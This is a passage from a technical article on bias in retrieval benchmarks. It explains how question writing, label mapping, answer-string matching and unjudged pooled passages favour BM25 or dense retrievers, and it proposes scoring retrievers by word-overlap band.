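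The table lists these properties with the 2019 results. The scores are exact match, the percentage of questions where the system's final answer exactly matches a reference answer after minor clean-up such as lowercasing. Both systems searched the same 13 million blocks of Wikipedia text and used the same type of reader, so they differ mainly in the retriever.

| Dataset | Writer knew the answer | Writer saw the evidence | Tool helped find the answer | BM25 | Learned retriever |
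|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No | No | Yes | 26.5 | 33.3 |
| WebQuestions | No | No | Yes | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| CuratedTrec | No | No | Yes | 21.3 | 30.1 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | No | No | 47.1 | 45.0 |
| SQuAD | Yes | Yes | No | 33.2 | 20.2 |

The learned retriever beat BM25 on all three datasets whose askers didn't know the answer and lost to it on the other two. Lee and colleagues concluded that finding the evidence resembles ordinary keyword search when question writers know the answer.

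Their example questions make this plausible. The Natural Questions example is "What does the zip in zip code stand for?" The TriviaQA example asks what "L. Fran Baum, author of The Wonderful Wizard of Oz" called his home in Hollywood. The trivia writer identifies Baum by both name and book, and each extra detail gives BM25 more rare words to match. People searching for the name of Baum's house would have no reason to mention the book.

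Individual errors show the same pattern. When asked how many senators each US state has, the BM25 system picked a passage about the Georgia Constitution, which allows the state's own senate up to 56 members. The passage was about states and senators but didn't answer the question. The learned retriever found a passage saying that two senators represent each state. But when the question named *Diary of a Wimpy Kid: Double Down*, BM25 found the page for that book, while the learned retriever returned a passage about the series.

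These results reflect 2019 technology. The learned retriever compressed each block of text into 128 numbers, and Lee and colleagues thought a vector that short couldn't represent every word as precisely as BM25 does. The dense retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues trained a year later used 768 numbers and a better training method. It beat BM25 on TriviaQA by 79.4% to 66.9% in top-20 accuracy, so a question writer's knowledge of the answer was no longer enough to put BM25 ahead. BM25 still won on SQuAD, which suggests that it benefits more from question writers seeing the page than from their knowing the answer, unless something else about SQuAD is responsible.

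### SQuAD's 536 articles

SQuAD started as a reading comprehension test. Its makers encouraged annotators to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting, but the questions still shared many words with their source paragraphs. This overlap matters less when the system receives the paragraph along with the question. It became a problem when researchers had systems search for the paragraph among millions instead of providing it.

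People who can see the page may also write questions that make no sense without it. Lee and colleagues quote a SQuAD question about which other AAA auto club "chose to simplify the divide". Someone who hasn't read the paragraph can't know what the divide is. If the paragraph uses the same phrase, BM25 can still find it easily.

The other possible reason for BM25's win is that SQuAD's roughly 100,000 questions come from only 536 articles, so training on SQuAD covers little of Wikipedia. This would hurt a trained retriever even if the questions shared no words with their paragraphs.

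Lee and colleagues scored each dataset on both a development set and a test set, which allows a rough check of which explanation matters more. For SQuAD, the development set was a random tenth of the training questions, so it covers articles that the retriever had trained on. The test set was SQuAD's original development set, which covers different articles. Annotators wrote the questions in both sets in the same way, so if shared words alone explained BM25's win, its lead should be about the same on both.

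| Dataset | Learned retriever's lead over BM25, development set | Learned retriever's lead over BM25, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | +6.5 | +6.8 |
| WebQuestions | +17.7 | +18.7 |
| CuratedTrec | +9.7 | +8.8 |
| TriviaQA | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| SQuAD | −1.6 | −13.0 |

On SQuAD, BM25 leads the learned retriever by 1.6 points on articles from the retriever's training data and by 13.0 points on new articles, so most of the gap appears only when the articles change. On the other four datasets, the two leads are within a point of each other.

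The 1.6-point difference on the development set probably understates the effect of overlap, because the learned retriever had an unfair advantage from training on many other questions about the same articles. The 13.0-point difference on the test set probably overstates it, because there the retriever was at an unfair disadvantage. The two sets also differ in ways unrelated to retrieval. BM25's score rose from 28.1 to 33.2 between them, perhaps because SQuAD's original development questions have several reference answers each and its training questions have one.

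Lewis and colleagues found about the same share of repeated questions in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, so repeated questions don't explain why the results for the two datasets differed.

Lee and colleagues urged researchers to stop training and evaluating open-domain systems on SQuAD because its questions come from only 536 articles. That reason matters less when a retriever is trained on other data and only tested on SQuAD. The word overlap between questions and their source pages is still a problem in that case. A smaller, statistical problem also remains, because the thousands of test questions cover only a few dozen articles and so provide fewer independent observations than their number suggests.

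The number of different pages behind the questions is a fourth thing to check when judging a benchmark. Back-formulated datasets tend to draw many questions from few pages because it takes an annotator less work to write more questions about a page they have already read than to read a new one.

### Taking questions from search logs

The surest way to keep the page's words out of a question is to collect the question before anyone has chosen a page. Natural Questions, which Google researchers published in 2019, works like this:

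1. The researchers took real queries from Google Search that looked like questions.
2. They ran each query through the search engine and kept it if a Wikipedia page appeared among the top five results.
3. An annotator received the question and that page, and marked the passage that answered it, usually a paragraph. If the page also contained a short answer, such as a name or a date, the annotator marked that too.
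4. If the page didn't answer the question, the annotator recorded that there was no answer.

When questions come from search queries, the annotator sees the page but can't change the question. Word overlap can still be high, but it reflects what searchers knew beforehand. *Defining Page-Centric Visual Document Retrieval and Evaluating Existing Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zuo and Sun, 2026) uses the contrast between such a dataset and SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD, as its model case. Both datasets consist of questions, passages and answers, so researchers can easily swap one for the other. But they represent different tasks, and their questions differ in vocabulary, specificity and sentence structure.

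One drawback of this method is that a search engine chooses the page. Lee and colleagues call the result a "moderate bias" towards whatever the tool returns. If the search engine favours pages that repeat the query's words, a question can overlap heavily with its labelled page even though its writer never saw that page. The annotator may never see a page that answers the question in other words. Hiding the page from the writer therefore removes only one source of word overlap.

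Many questions also have to be discarded. Annotators found a passage that answered the question for only about half of the Natural Questions examples. Lee and colleagues needed short answers, so they kept only questions with an answer of at most five tokens, which left 87,925 of the 307,373 training questions. This filtering changes what the benchmark tests, because the remaining questions are those with a short answer on a Wikipedia page that Google found. Any benchmark that requires an answer for every question needs some filter of this type, and its builder should report how many questions each step removed.

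Questions from search logs are messy too. *You Make me Feel like a Natural Question*, by Kabir, Sung and colleagues, describes datasets of natural questions as expensive, slow to collect, and prone to ambiguous or badly formed questions. It proposes generating short, web-style questions automatically from trivia questions instead. This is cheaper, but it changes only the style of the questions, which were still written by people who knew the answers. It might also remove much of the extra detail that helps BM25, which would be useful in itself.

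Finally, this approach requires search logs, which Google, Microsoft and Excite had but most university groups don't. It can still be done in other languages. *A Benchmark Suite of Japanese Natural Questions* (Uematsu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese counterpart with 16,871 questions from the logs of a Japanese search engine, annotated by crowd workers. An organisation that wants to test search over its own documents may be in a better position than a university, because it probably has logs from its internal search.

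### Showing the writer part of the page

Dataset builders who have no search logs can ask people to write questions but limit what they see. The best-known example is TyDi QA, a dataset in eleven languages that Google researchers published in 2020. Each writer saw only the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and had to ask something they wanted to know that those characters didn't answer. The researchers then ran the question through Google Search, restricted to Wikipedia in the same language, and took the top-ranked article. An annotator looked for the answer in that article and could record that there was none.

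TyDi QA counts how many words each question shares with the 200 characters around its answer, and does the same for two other multilingual datasets, MLQA and XQuAD. MLQA's writers worked from the passage, and XQuAD is a translation of part of SQuAD. The overlap is substantially lower in TyDi QA, in line with the evidence from SQuAD and Natural Questions.

That check covers only the text near the answer, and it counts shared words without adjusting for question length, so shorter questions score lower. TyDi QA writers see the opening of a Wikipedia article, which nearly always contains the name of its subject, so they have usually seen the term that is most useful for finding the page. Showing them only this snippet keeps them from copying the sentence with the answer, but does little to keep the article's name out of the question. For a benchmark that ranks whole pages, the name may matter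 more.

The drawbacks are similar to those of log questions. A search engine still picks the page, and writers often ask things that Wikipedia doesn't cover, so many questions go unanswered. Benchmark builders must also pay people to write the questions, and a 100-character snippet is a weak substitute for a real need to know.

More recent benchmarks apply the same idea to collections of PDF reports, slides and manuals, where a retriever ranks pages that may contain tables and charts. According to Zhang and colleagues, many early benchmarks in this field took datasets of questions about a given page image and used them as search queries, so the questions, like SQuAD's, were written with the page in view. In their review of 42 benchmarks in this field, questions that come from real users, independently of the collection, are uncommon.

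The ViDoRe series of benchmarks moved towards questions written without sight of the page. *ViDoRe Benchmark V2* (2025) introduced what it calls blind contextual querying, in which language models wrote questions from limited information, such as summaries and metadata, and people then reviewed and refined them. This method produced many questions unrelated to the collection, which the builders had to filter out. *NanoVDR* (2026) reports best nDCG@5 scores of over 90 on the first ViDoRe, 59–65 on the second and 57–59 on the third. The drop is consistent with the idea that the first version's questions made their source pages easy to find, but the documents, languages and types of question also changed, so the whole drop can't be attributed to hiding the pages.

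The third version, *ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé and colleagues, 2026), brought in human writers. It has 26,000 pages in ten sets of documents and 3,099 questions from three sources: people looking at the actual pages, people who saw only summaries, and a language model working from summaries. In another step of the same pipeline, a language model had written those summaries. It summarised each section of each document, and also combined two or three related sections into one summary so that some questions would need evidence from several places.

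To match the questions to pages, the team then had a vision model flag the candidate pages that looked relevant to each question, and threw out any question with more than 30 flagged pages. Human annotators rated the flagged pages, and a page counted as relevant only if at least two people agreed. The whole project took 12,000 hours of human work, or nearly four hours for each remaining question, including time spent writing answers and drawing boxes around the evidence.

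A model that summarises a section will probably keep its product names, chemical terms and abbreviations, since the summary would be useless without them. A question writer who sees only the summary is unlikely to copy a sentence from the page but can easily copy its rarest words, which BM25 weights most. People outside the organisation that produced a document may not know these terms, while its staff use them every day. Whether summary-based questions have realistic overlap depends on which group the benchmark represents.

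BM25 has an average nDCG@10 of only 20.3 on ViDoRe V3, against 51.0 for the best dense retriever that works from text. The average covers questions translated into six languages, while the documents are in English and French, so the gap doesn't prove that hiding the pages from the question writers reduced word overlap. A Spanish question shares few words with an English page, whatever its writer had seen. Loison and colleagues find that retrievers in general score 2–3 points higher when the question and the document are in the same language. BM25 should lose far more than that from translation, because it can only match words.

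ViDoRe V3 allows a much better test than comparing SQuAD with Natural Questions, because people with the pages and people with only summaries wrote questions about the same collections, and all the questions went through the same labelling process. Scoring BM25 and a dense retriever separately on the two sets of questions, using only questions in the documents' own language, would show how much sight of the page helps word matching. Any benchmark builder who mixes question sources can make this comparison possible with almost no extra work by recording exactly what each question's writer saw.

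## Passages chosen or labelled by a match score

Even when question writers don't see the source page, someone still has to label the correct passage, and benchmark builders often use word matching to do so. They may shortlist candidates by shared words, use a similarity score to carry old labels over to a new copy of Wikipedia, or accept any passage that contains the answer. Retrieved passages that no annotator has seen usually count as wrong. Each of these practices can change a retriever's score, and some favour BM25.

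### Candidates that had to share a word

QASent, a 2007 dataset built from TREC questions, tests answer sentence selection, in which a system must rank the sentences that answer a question above those that don't. Its builders took candidate sentences from documents that TREC contestants' systems had returned, and kept only those that shared at least one content word with the question.

Yang and colleagues built WikiQA partly to avoid that rule, and took every sentence in the page's summary as a candidate. QASent's rule would have excluded the sentence about the Spanish Crown that answers "How did Seminole war end?"

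The rule removes both right and wrong sentences, but it still inflates the score of a system that ranks sentences by counting shared words. Such a system puts sentences with no shared words at the bottom of its list. Removing a wrong sentence from the bottom doesn't change the system's score, but removing a right one hides the system's failure to rank it higher.

Yang and colleagues ran the same systems on both datasets. The scores are mean average precision.

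| System | QASent | WikiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Count of shared words | 0.592 | 0.489 |
| Neural network | 0.559 | 0.619 |
| Neural network plus word counts | 0.695 | 0.652 |

The simple word count beat the neural network on QASent but clearly lost to it on WikiQA. Adding word counts to the network raised its score by 0.136 on QASent but only by 0.033 on WikiQA.

The reversal fits the idea that QASent's rule favoured word matching, but the datasets differ in other ways. Some of QASent's questions came from TREC's editors, while WikiQA's came from Bing's logs. Questions asking for a description or definition make up 36% of WikiQA and 7% of QASent. The network also had only 94 questions to learn from in QASent, compared with 873 answerable ones in WikiQA, while a word count needs no training. Too little training data could make the network lose on QASent even without the rule. QASent's test set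 also has only 68 questions, which is few for judging a gap of 0.033.

Yang and colleagues could have told these explanations apart by applying QASent's rule to WikiQA's candidates, but they didn't. The rule would delete every candidate that shares no content word with its question, including 20.3% of the answer sentences, and leave the questions and the other candidates unchanged.

### One set of questions, three ways of finding passages

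Rybak, Przybyła and Ogrodniczuk (2022), in *PolQA*, came closer to isolating the effect of shortlisting, because they looked for passages for the same 7,000 Polish quiz questions in three ways:

1. People searched freely, using Google or Wikipedia's own search, and collected up to five passages per question.
2. A dense retriever trained on those passages proposed five per question.
3. BM25 picked 100 passages per question, and a re-ranker cut them to five.

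In all three cases, annotators then checked whether each passage answered the question. Each overlap figure below is the share of the question's words, reduced to dictionary forms, that occur in a passage the annotators accepted.

| How the passages were found | Overlap | Questions with an accepted passage |
|---|---|---|
| People searching | 35.6% | 6,296 |
| Dense retriever | 42.8% | 4,456 |
| BM25 and re-ranker | 51.5% | 5,402 |

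The passages that BM25 proposed have much higher overlap than those that people found, even though annotators checked both. Annotators could remove wrong passages from the BM25 shortlist, but they couldn't add right ones that BM25 had missed. The passages they rejected had an overlap of 47.9%, nearly as high as the accepted ones, so most of the overlap came from the shortlisting.

Each row covers a somewhat different subset of the questions, so some of the difference may come from which questions each method could handle. Google and Wikipedia's search also match words to some extent, so 35.6% may be higher than the overlap of a typical correct passage.

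To avoid this bias, Rybak and colleagues limited the correct passages in their validation and test sets to those that people had found. As a result, only 3,252 of the 5,938 correct passages they knew of for the 1,000 test questions count. A retriever gets no credit for returning any of the other 2,686.

Using the BM25 shortlist for training data did no visible harm. A retriever trained on those passages found a correct passage in its top ten for 62.0% of test questions, against 51.5% for one trained on the passages people had found. Annotators spent 68 seconds per question with the shortlist, compared with 376 seconds with the method that started with free searching. A benchmark builder can reasonably use the shortlist for training data and the slower method for the test set.

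### Carrying labels over to a new copy of Wikipedia

Wikipedia's text changes, so a passage that an annotator marked in 2011 may not exist in the copy that a retriever searches today. Benchmark builders then have to find the passage again, usually with a mapping score that compares the old supporting text with the new.

Jurczyk and colleagues moved WikiQA, SelQA and SQuAD to a copy of Wikipedia from August 2016:

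1. They indexed its paragraphs in Lucene by single words, two-word runs and three-word runs.
2. They submitted each answer sentence as a search and kept the top five paragraphs.
3. They compared the answer sentence with every sentence in those paragraphs and calculated three cosine similarities, *n*<sub>1</sub> for single words, *n*<sub>2</sub> for two-word runs and *n*<sub>3</sub> for three-word runs.
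4. They combined the three into one score:

$$t=0.25\,n_1+0.35\,n_2+0.4\,n_3$$

5. If a sentence reached a threshold, its paragraph became the supporting passage. Otherwise they had no label for the question.

A sentence with similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 scores 0.20 + 0.175 + 0.08 = 0.455, so it passes at a threshold of 0.4 but fails at 0.5.

The sentence "Ida Krol constructed the Varnholm beacon in 1871" shows what such a score can and can't detect. The table gives the scores of three sentences that might appear in a later edition of the page, calculated with plain counts for the similarities.

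| Sentence in the new copy | *n*<sub>1</sub> | *n*<sub>2</sub> | *n*<sub>3</sub> | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida Krol built the Varnholm beacon in 1871. | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| The Varnholm beacon was constructed by Ida Krol in 1871. | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Ida Krol constructed the Varnholm pier in 1893. | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The second sentence states the original fact but fails the 0.5 threshold, while the third describes a different structure and passes. If an editor had reordered the original sentence and the page also mentioned the pier, the method would choose the sentence about the pier. Three-quarters of the score's weight goes to runs of words, so changing the word order can lower the score more than changing the fact.

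### What the threshold does to the scores

Jurczyk and colleagues tried three thresholds, and checked 50 of the accepted passages by hand for each dataset and threshold.

| Threshold | WikiQA: kept | WikiQA: correct | SelQA: kept | SelQA: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96.9% | 92% | 94.3% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 91.7% | 94% | 90.3% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 84.6% | 100% | 87.0% | 98% |

They chose a threshold of 0.4. A stricter threshold seems to give cleaner labels and fewer questions, as expected, but samples of 50 are too small to show how much cleaner. If 47 of 50 passages are correct (94%), the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. Even 50 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of 93%. The samples therefore can't show that 0.4 is more accurate than 0.3.

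For SQuAD, all three thresholds kept 95.6% of the answer sentences, and all 50 samples were correct. Jurczyk and colleagues attribute this to SQuAD's use of a more recent copy of Wikipedia. The loss therefore depends on a dataset's age, and within a dataset it affects the questions whose pages have changed most. Those questions are unlikely to be a random sample, because pages about living people, sports teams and current events get more edits than pages about books of the Bible.

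At the 0.4 threshold, Jurczyk and colleagues kept 1,139 of WikiQA's 1,242 answer sentences, and Lucene found the right paragraph in its top five for 142 of them (12.47%). Its score on the full set would be 11.4% if it failed on all 103 missing items and 19.7% if it succeeded on all of them. Neither extreme is likely, but readers can't work out this range if a builder reports only the 12.47%.

The other source of bias is that the method accepts only one paragraph as correct. Many Wikipedia paragraphs could say that Paul wrote Second Corinthians, including some in the article about Paul. A search that returns any paragraph other than the accepted one counts as a failure.

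This rule probably hurts WikiQA more than SQuAD. People wrote SQuAD's questions while reading the labelled paragraph, so the words tend to point to that paragraph alone. WikiQA's questions came from Bing users and have no such tie. Lucene's results are consistent with this. It ranked the labelled paragraph first for 4.4% of WikiQA questions and in the top 20 for 22.4%, against 19.9% and 46.7% on SQuAD. Jurczyk and colleagues attribute the gap to WikiQA's short questions, and the single label may be a second reason. Checking by hand the paragraphs Lucene returned for a hundred "failed" questions would show how large each effect is.

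### KILT's mapping to a single copy

Petroni and colleagues faced the same problem on a larger scale when they moved eleven datasets to a Wikipedia copy of 1 August 2019, with 5.9 million articles. They first find the original page in the new copy, following Wikipedia's redirects if the title has changed, and then search that page for the stretch of text with the highest BLEU score against the original supporting text. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts shared runs of words, usually up to four words long.

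Searching only the original page avoids accepting a similar sentence from an unrelated article, a mistake the 2018 method allows. But it misses facts that have moved to another article.

Petroni and colleagues removed test and development items with a BLEU score below 0.5 but kept all the training items. This removed 18% of the test and development items on average, not counting the entity-linking datasets, where the answer is a whole page. Their threshold of 0.5 isn't comparable with the 0.5 of Jurczyk and colleagues, because the two scores are calculated differently.

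The filter removes a question if any of its supporting passages falls below the threshold, so it is more likely to remove questions that need several. HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two pages, has an average of 2.4 supporting passages per question. If each passage independently had a 90% chance of meeting the threshold, a question with one passage would have a 90% chance of staying in the benchmark, and a question with three would have a 73% chance. The filter can thus have the unintended effect of removing more of the complex questions.

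As a check, they compared results before and after the move. A question-answering system using the dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues gave an exact answer to 42.6% of the development questions in the new version of Natural Questions, close to the 41.5% in the original paper. This suggests that the move had little effect on the average, but it doesn't show what happened to the dropped questions.

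Karpukhin and colleagues had also matched labelled passages to their own collection, and lost more questions. They couldn't find a match for 26% of the Natural Questions training set, which shrank from 79,168 questions to 58,880, because the Wikipedia versions or the text processing differed. Their test scores didn't depend on matching passages, because they scored retrieval by looking for the answer's text.

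### A passage counts because it contains the answer

Answer-string match avoids labelling passages by crediting a retriever for any passage that contains the answer's text. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) reported the share of questions whose answer appeared in the top five Wikipedia pages, and Karpukhin and colleagues used the same idea for 100-word passages.

String matching accepts passages that mention the answer for some other reason, and it misses passages that express the answer differently, such as "the Big Apple" for "New York". The TREC contests used human judges instead. According to NIST's *QA Judgments*, TREC-9's strict marking counted an answer as wrong if the cited document didn't support it, while the lenient marking accepted it. String matching is closer to the lenient marking.

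Several researchers have estimated how often the answer's presence misleads:

| Source | What it checked | Answer present without support |
|---|---|---|
| *TriviaQA* (2017) | Documents containing the answer | Under 25% |
| *Evidentiality-guided Generation* (2021) | Top passages for 20 questions from Natural Questions | 30% |
| Joren and colleagues (2024) | 115 questions with retrieved text | 13% |

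*TriviaQA* (2017) introduced the dataset, and its figure is for whole documents. In *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021), the passages came from the top three results of the retriever trained by Karpukhin and colleagues. With 20 questions, the true rate could be between about 15% and 52%.

The best recent estimate against human labels comes from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 115 pairs of a question and a retrieved context by hand, according to whether the context had enough information to answer the question. Against these labels, the string check had a precision of 0.870 and a recall of 0.758. These figures imply that 7 of the 54 contexts containing the answer's text were insufficient (about 13%, plausibly 6% to 24% given the sample size), and that 15 of the 62 sufficient contexts didn't contain that text (about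 24%). Joren and colleagues chose difficult examples, with closely related but insufficient text, so the check may make fewer errors on ordinary passages.

A newer comparison covers more data but gives less information about false positives. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Chunk Selection for Mobile Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had GPT-5.1 judge whether retrieved passages contained enough evidence to answer questions from three datasets. The string check agreed with the model on 78% of passages. The other 22% combines the string check's false positives and false negatives with any mistakes by GPT-5.1, which was told not to infer anything and may have rejected passages that most people would accept.

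Errors in the labels matter most when they affect one retriever more than another. *Improving Passage Retrieval with Zero-Shot Question Generation* (2022) gives an example. The string check accepts BM25's top passage, which contains the answer's text but doesn't answer the question, and rejects a re-ranker's top passage, which does answer it. Both errors help BM25, but this is one hand-picked example, and nobody has shown that such errors favour BM25 across a whole benchmark.

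They are also unlikely to explain the larger gaps. On Natural Questions, the dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues led BM25 by 78.4% to 59.1% in top-20 accuracy. If 13% of the dense retriever's successes were false and none of BM25's were, it would still lead by 68% to 59%. The same correction would eliminate a lead of three or four points.

Accidental matches become more common as the list of retrieved passages gets longer. Suppose that 2% of irrelevant passages contain the answer by chance, which is plausible for answers such as "two" or "France". A retriever that returns only irrelevant passages would get credit on 33% of such questions if its top 20 passages are checked, and on 87% if its top 100 are. Builders who use this measure should prefer a short list and report results for numbers, years and country names separately.

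String matching has also shaped training data. For three of their datasets, Karpukhin and colleagues trained on BM25's highest-ranked passage that contained the answer, and discarded a question if none of BM25's top 100 did. This reduced TriviaQA from 78,785 training questions to 60,413. A dense retriever trained this way learns from passages that word matching could already find. In their experiments, though, training on properly labelled passages brought only a small improvement, so the effect was mild, as it was with PolQA.

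### Passages that nobody judged

When annotators read passages, they can cover only a small part of the collection. Benchmark builders usually use pooling, which means they combine the top results of several retrievers and have annotators judge those. Every other passage counts as wrong. This favors retrievers similar to those used to build the pool, because their results have already been judged, while a different kind of retriever may return correct passages that no one has read.

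Thakur and colleagues measured the effect on TREC-COVID, one of the datasets in BEIR. It has 50 questions about the pandemic and a collection of 171,332 scientific articles, and its pool came from the many teams in a contest. They counted the unjudged results in each system's top ten, then judged these 980 question-article pairs themselves, without knowing which system had returned which article.

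| System | Type | Unjudged in top 10 | nDCG@10 before | nDCG@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word matching | 6.4% | 0.656 | 0.668 |
| docT5query | BM25 with generated questions added to each article | 2.8% | 0.713 | 0.714 |
| DeepCT | BM25 with learned word weights | 19.4% | 0.406 | 0.472 |
| BM25 and re-ranker | Re-ranked word matching | 1.6% | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| ANCE | Dense | 14.4% | 0.654 | 0.735 |
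| TAS-B | Dense | 31.8% | 0.481 | 0.555 |
| DPR (Karpukhin and colleagues) | Dense | 30.6% | 0.332 | 0.445 |
| ColBERT | One vector per word | 12.4% | 0.677 | 0.735 |

ANCE and BM25 were practically tied before the extra judgments, but ANCE led by 0.067 afterwards. It also overtook docT5query, which had been well ahead, so a researcher relying on the original labels would have chosen a different system.

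Two of the dense retrievers, TAS-B and DPR, gained a good deal from the extra judgments but stayed far behind BM25. TAS-B had more than twice ANCE's share of unjudged results yet gained slightly less, so its unjudged articles must have been relevant less often. One likely reason is that TAS-B tends to return very short documents. The median length of the documents it returned on this dataset was 10 words, against 160 for ANCE. A high share of unjudged results makes a score uncertain, but the true score may still be low.

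DeepCT matches words, as BM25 does, but almost a fifth of its top results had no relevance judgment. These gaps depend on how much a system's results differ from those of the pooled systems, and a system can differ without using vectors.

This experiment used 50 questions and one dataset, so it doesn't show how large the effect is elsewhere. It may be larger, because TREC-COVID's pool was broad for the field. According to Thakur and colleagues, the builders of BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, found candidates by matching terms, and seven of the eight techniques used to build a dataset of tweets relied on matching words. Such datasets favour BM25, because the labelled passages have high overlap as a result of how they were found, and correct passages with low overlap are missing from the labels.

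Recent evidence suggests that the problem grows as retrievers improve. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examined conversational systems that should decline to answer when retrieval has found nothing useful. Retrieval counts as having found nothing useful when none of the retrieved passages has a positive label. This test is less reliable for better retrievers because they find more passages that answer the question but have no label. The benchmark would then penalise a system for answering correctly.

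### Filling the gaps, and what remains

The most direct remedy is to pool passages from several kinds of retriever. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022) built *DuReaderretrieval*, a Chinese benchmark, from real queries to the search engine Baidu. They first labelled passages by a match score, counting a passage as right if some stretch of it had an F1 score of at least 0.5 against an answer that an annotator had written. For the development and test sets, they then pooled the top 50 passages from BM25 and four neural retrievers, had a re-ranker choose five per query, and asked annotators to judge those. The average number of right passages per query rose from 2.43 to 4.91, and 71.5% of queries had at least one right passage that the match score had missed.

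The labels still missed some correct passages. The preprint of the same paper, *DuReader_retrieval* (2022), describes a check of the best baseline's top five passages for each of 100 queries, chosen so that none of the 500 passages had a positive label. About 14.8% of the passages should have been labelled positive. A pool can't include a passage that every contributing retriever missed, and here the re-ranker also limited what annotators saw.

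Petroni and colleagues did something similar for Natural Questions, showing annotators passages from a word-matching retriever, two dense systems and one that looks up named entities. The average number of accepted pages per question rose from 1 to 1.57. The study included only passages that shared at least 10% of their tokens with the answer, which excludes most answers phrased in other words. The annotators also often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.3. Requiring two of three annotators to accept a passage reduces the errors, but the new labels are still far from certain.

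The second remedy is to judge the unlabelled passages that a new retriever returns whenever someone tests one, as Thakur and colleagues did. This takes less work than it may seem. Annotators for PolQA took 13.6 seconds on average to check a short passage. Judging the top ten results of five retrievers on 1,000 questions would mean at most 50,000 checks, or about 190 hours, and fewer in practice because the results would overlap and some already have labels. Long or technical passages would take longer.

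A language model can do much of this labelling. In the test by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, agreed with the human labels on 93% of items without being given the answer, compared with 81% for the string check. But accuracy varies by model. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* gave several models 858 contexts retrieved for a different conversation, which should almost never have answered the question. Qwen3-14B accepted none of them and phi-4 accepted 4.1%, while smaller models accepted between 6.8% and 30.7%. The two larger models also rejected about 7% of contexts that did contain the labelled passage. A builder should test a model on both kinds of context before trusting its labels.

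The third remedy takes the least work, and every benchmark result should include it. Researchers report the share of unjudged passages in each retriever's top ten next to its score. Similar shares make a comparison safer but don't guarantee that the missing judgments affect both retrievers equally. TAS-B and DPR both had just over 30% of their results unjudged, yet the extra judgments raised DPR's score by 0.113 and TAS-B's by only 0.074. If the shares differ greatly, researchers can compute the scores twice, first counting unjudged passages as wrong and then as right. If a retriever still leads when its own unjudged passages count as wrong and its rival's count as right, its lead doesn't depend on the missing judgments. Otherwise, the comparison needs more judgments before anyone relies on it.

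## Testing whether overlap changes which retriever wins

Even when a benchmark's questions and labels are already fixed, as they usually are, evaluators can test whether word overlap determined which retriever won. They can score each retriever separately on groups of questions with similar overlap (overlap bands), then recalculate the averages for the mix of questions in real use. This needs no retrieval runs beyond those already in the evaluation.

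A benchmark's overall BM25 score can't replace this test, because only scores by overlap band would show where a retriever's gain came from. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* argues that BM25's low hit rates on its two benchmarks rule out keyword effects as the source of its dense retriever's gains. But BM25 still succeeds on more than a fifth of the questions in the harder benchmark, and a gain on the whole set could come mainly from questions like those.

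### Two retrievers that swap places

Suppose retriever A finds the supporting passage for 90% of high-overlap questions and 40% of low-overlap questions, while retriever B finds it for 80% and 60%. If *p* is the share of high-overlap questions in the test set, their overall scores are:

$$A(p)=90p+40(1-p)=40+50p,\qquad B(p)=80p+60(1-p)=60+20p$$

| Share of high-overlap questions | A | B | Leader |
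|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 76 | A |
| 66.7% | 73.3 | 73.3 | Tie |
| 30% | 55 | 66 | B |

An organisation that relied on a benchmark with 80% high-overlap questions would choose A, but if only 30% of its users' questions had high overlap, B would serve them better. Setting the two formulas equal gives 30*p* = 20, so the retrievers tie at *p* = 2/3.

The ranking can reverse only because each retriever leads in one band. If A led in both, it would lead under every mix, although the size of its lead would vary. It is therefore worth checking the per-band scores before estimating the real mix.

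With more than two bands the arithmetic is the same. Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Averages*, write a retriever's score in real use as the sum of its band scores *μ<sub>k</sub>*, each multiplied by the share *w<sub>k</sub>* of real questions in that band. If the benchmark has shares *ŵ<sub>k</sub>* instead, its average is off by:

$$\text{bias}=\sum_k(\hat{w}_k-w_k)\,\mu_k$$

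For A, this is (0.8 − 0.3) × 90 + (0.2 − 0.7) × 40 = 25 points, and for B it is 10 points. The benchmark overstates both retrievers' scores, but it overstates A's by 15 points more, which turns A's 11-point deficit into a 4-point lead.

### The procedure

1. Run BM25, tuned on separate questions, and the other retrievers. Keep the result for every question.
2. Calculate each question's overlap with its supporting passage, and sort the questions into bands with cut points chosen before looking at any scores.
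3. Score each retriever in each band, with a confidence interval for the difference between retrievers.
4. Estimate how many real questions fall into each band.
5. Multiply each band's score by its real share and add up the results.

Tuning matters because a badly configured BM25 can lose on high-overlap questions that it should win. Guo and colleagues compared two versions of BM25 that differed only in how they prepared the text. The first split it into words and kept capital letters, while the second split it into word pieces and normalised it. On Natural Questions, the second version ranked the right sentence first for 25.3% of questions, compared with 10.1% for the first. The questions came from Google users, who mostly type in lowercase, so the first version probably failed to match many names. On two other datasets, one made of *Jeopardy!* clues, the choice of version decided whether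 BM25 beat a trained neural retriever.

Published baselines can be weak too. When Karpukhin and colleagues tested their dense retriever, DPR, on TriviaQA, it led BM25 by 12.5 points in top-20 accuracy. In *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Mao, He and colleagues (2020) reran both systems on the same questions, using the Anserini search toolkit's default BM25 settings. DPR scored 80.2% and BM25 77.3%, a gap of 2.9 points.

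Klearman and colleagues recommend defining the bands in a way that people can interpret and that doesn't depend on any of the retrievers being compared. The IDF-weighted share of question words that appear in the supporting passage meets both conditions. Two or three bands are enough for most benchmarks, since each band needs a few hundred questions to give useful confidence intervals.

### Intervals for each band

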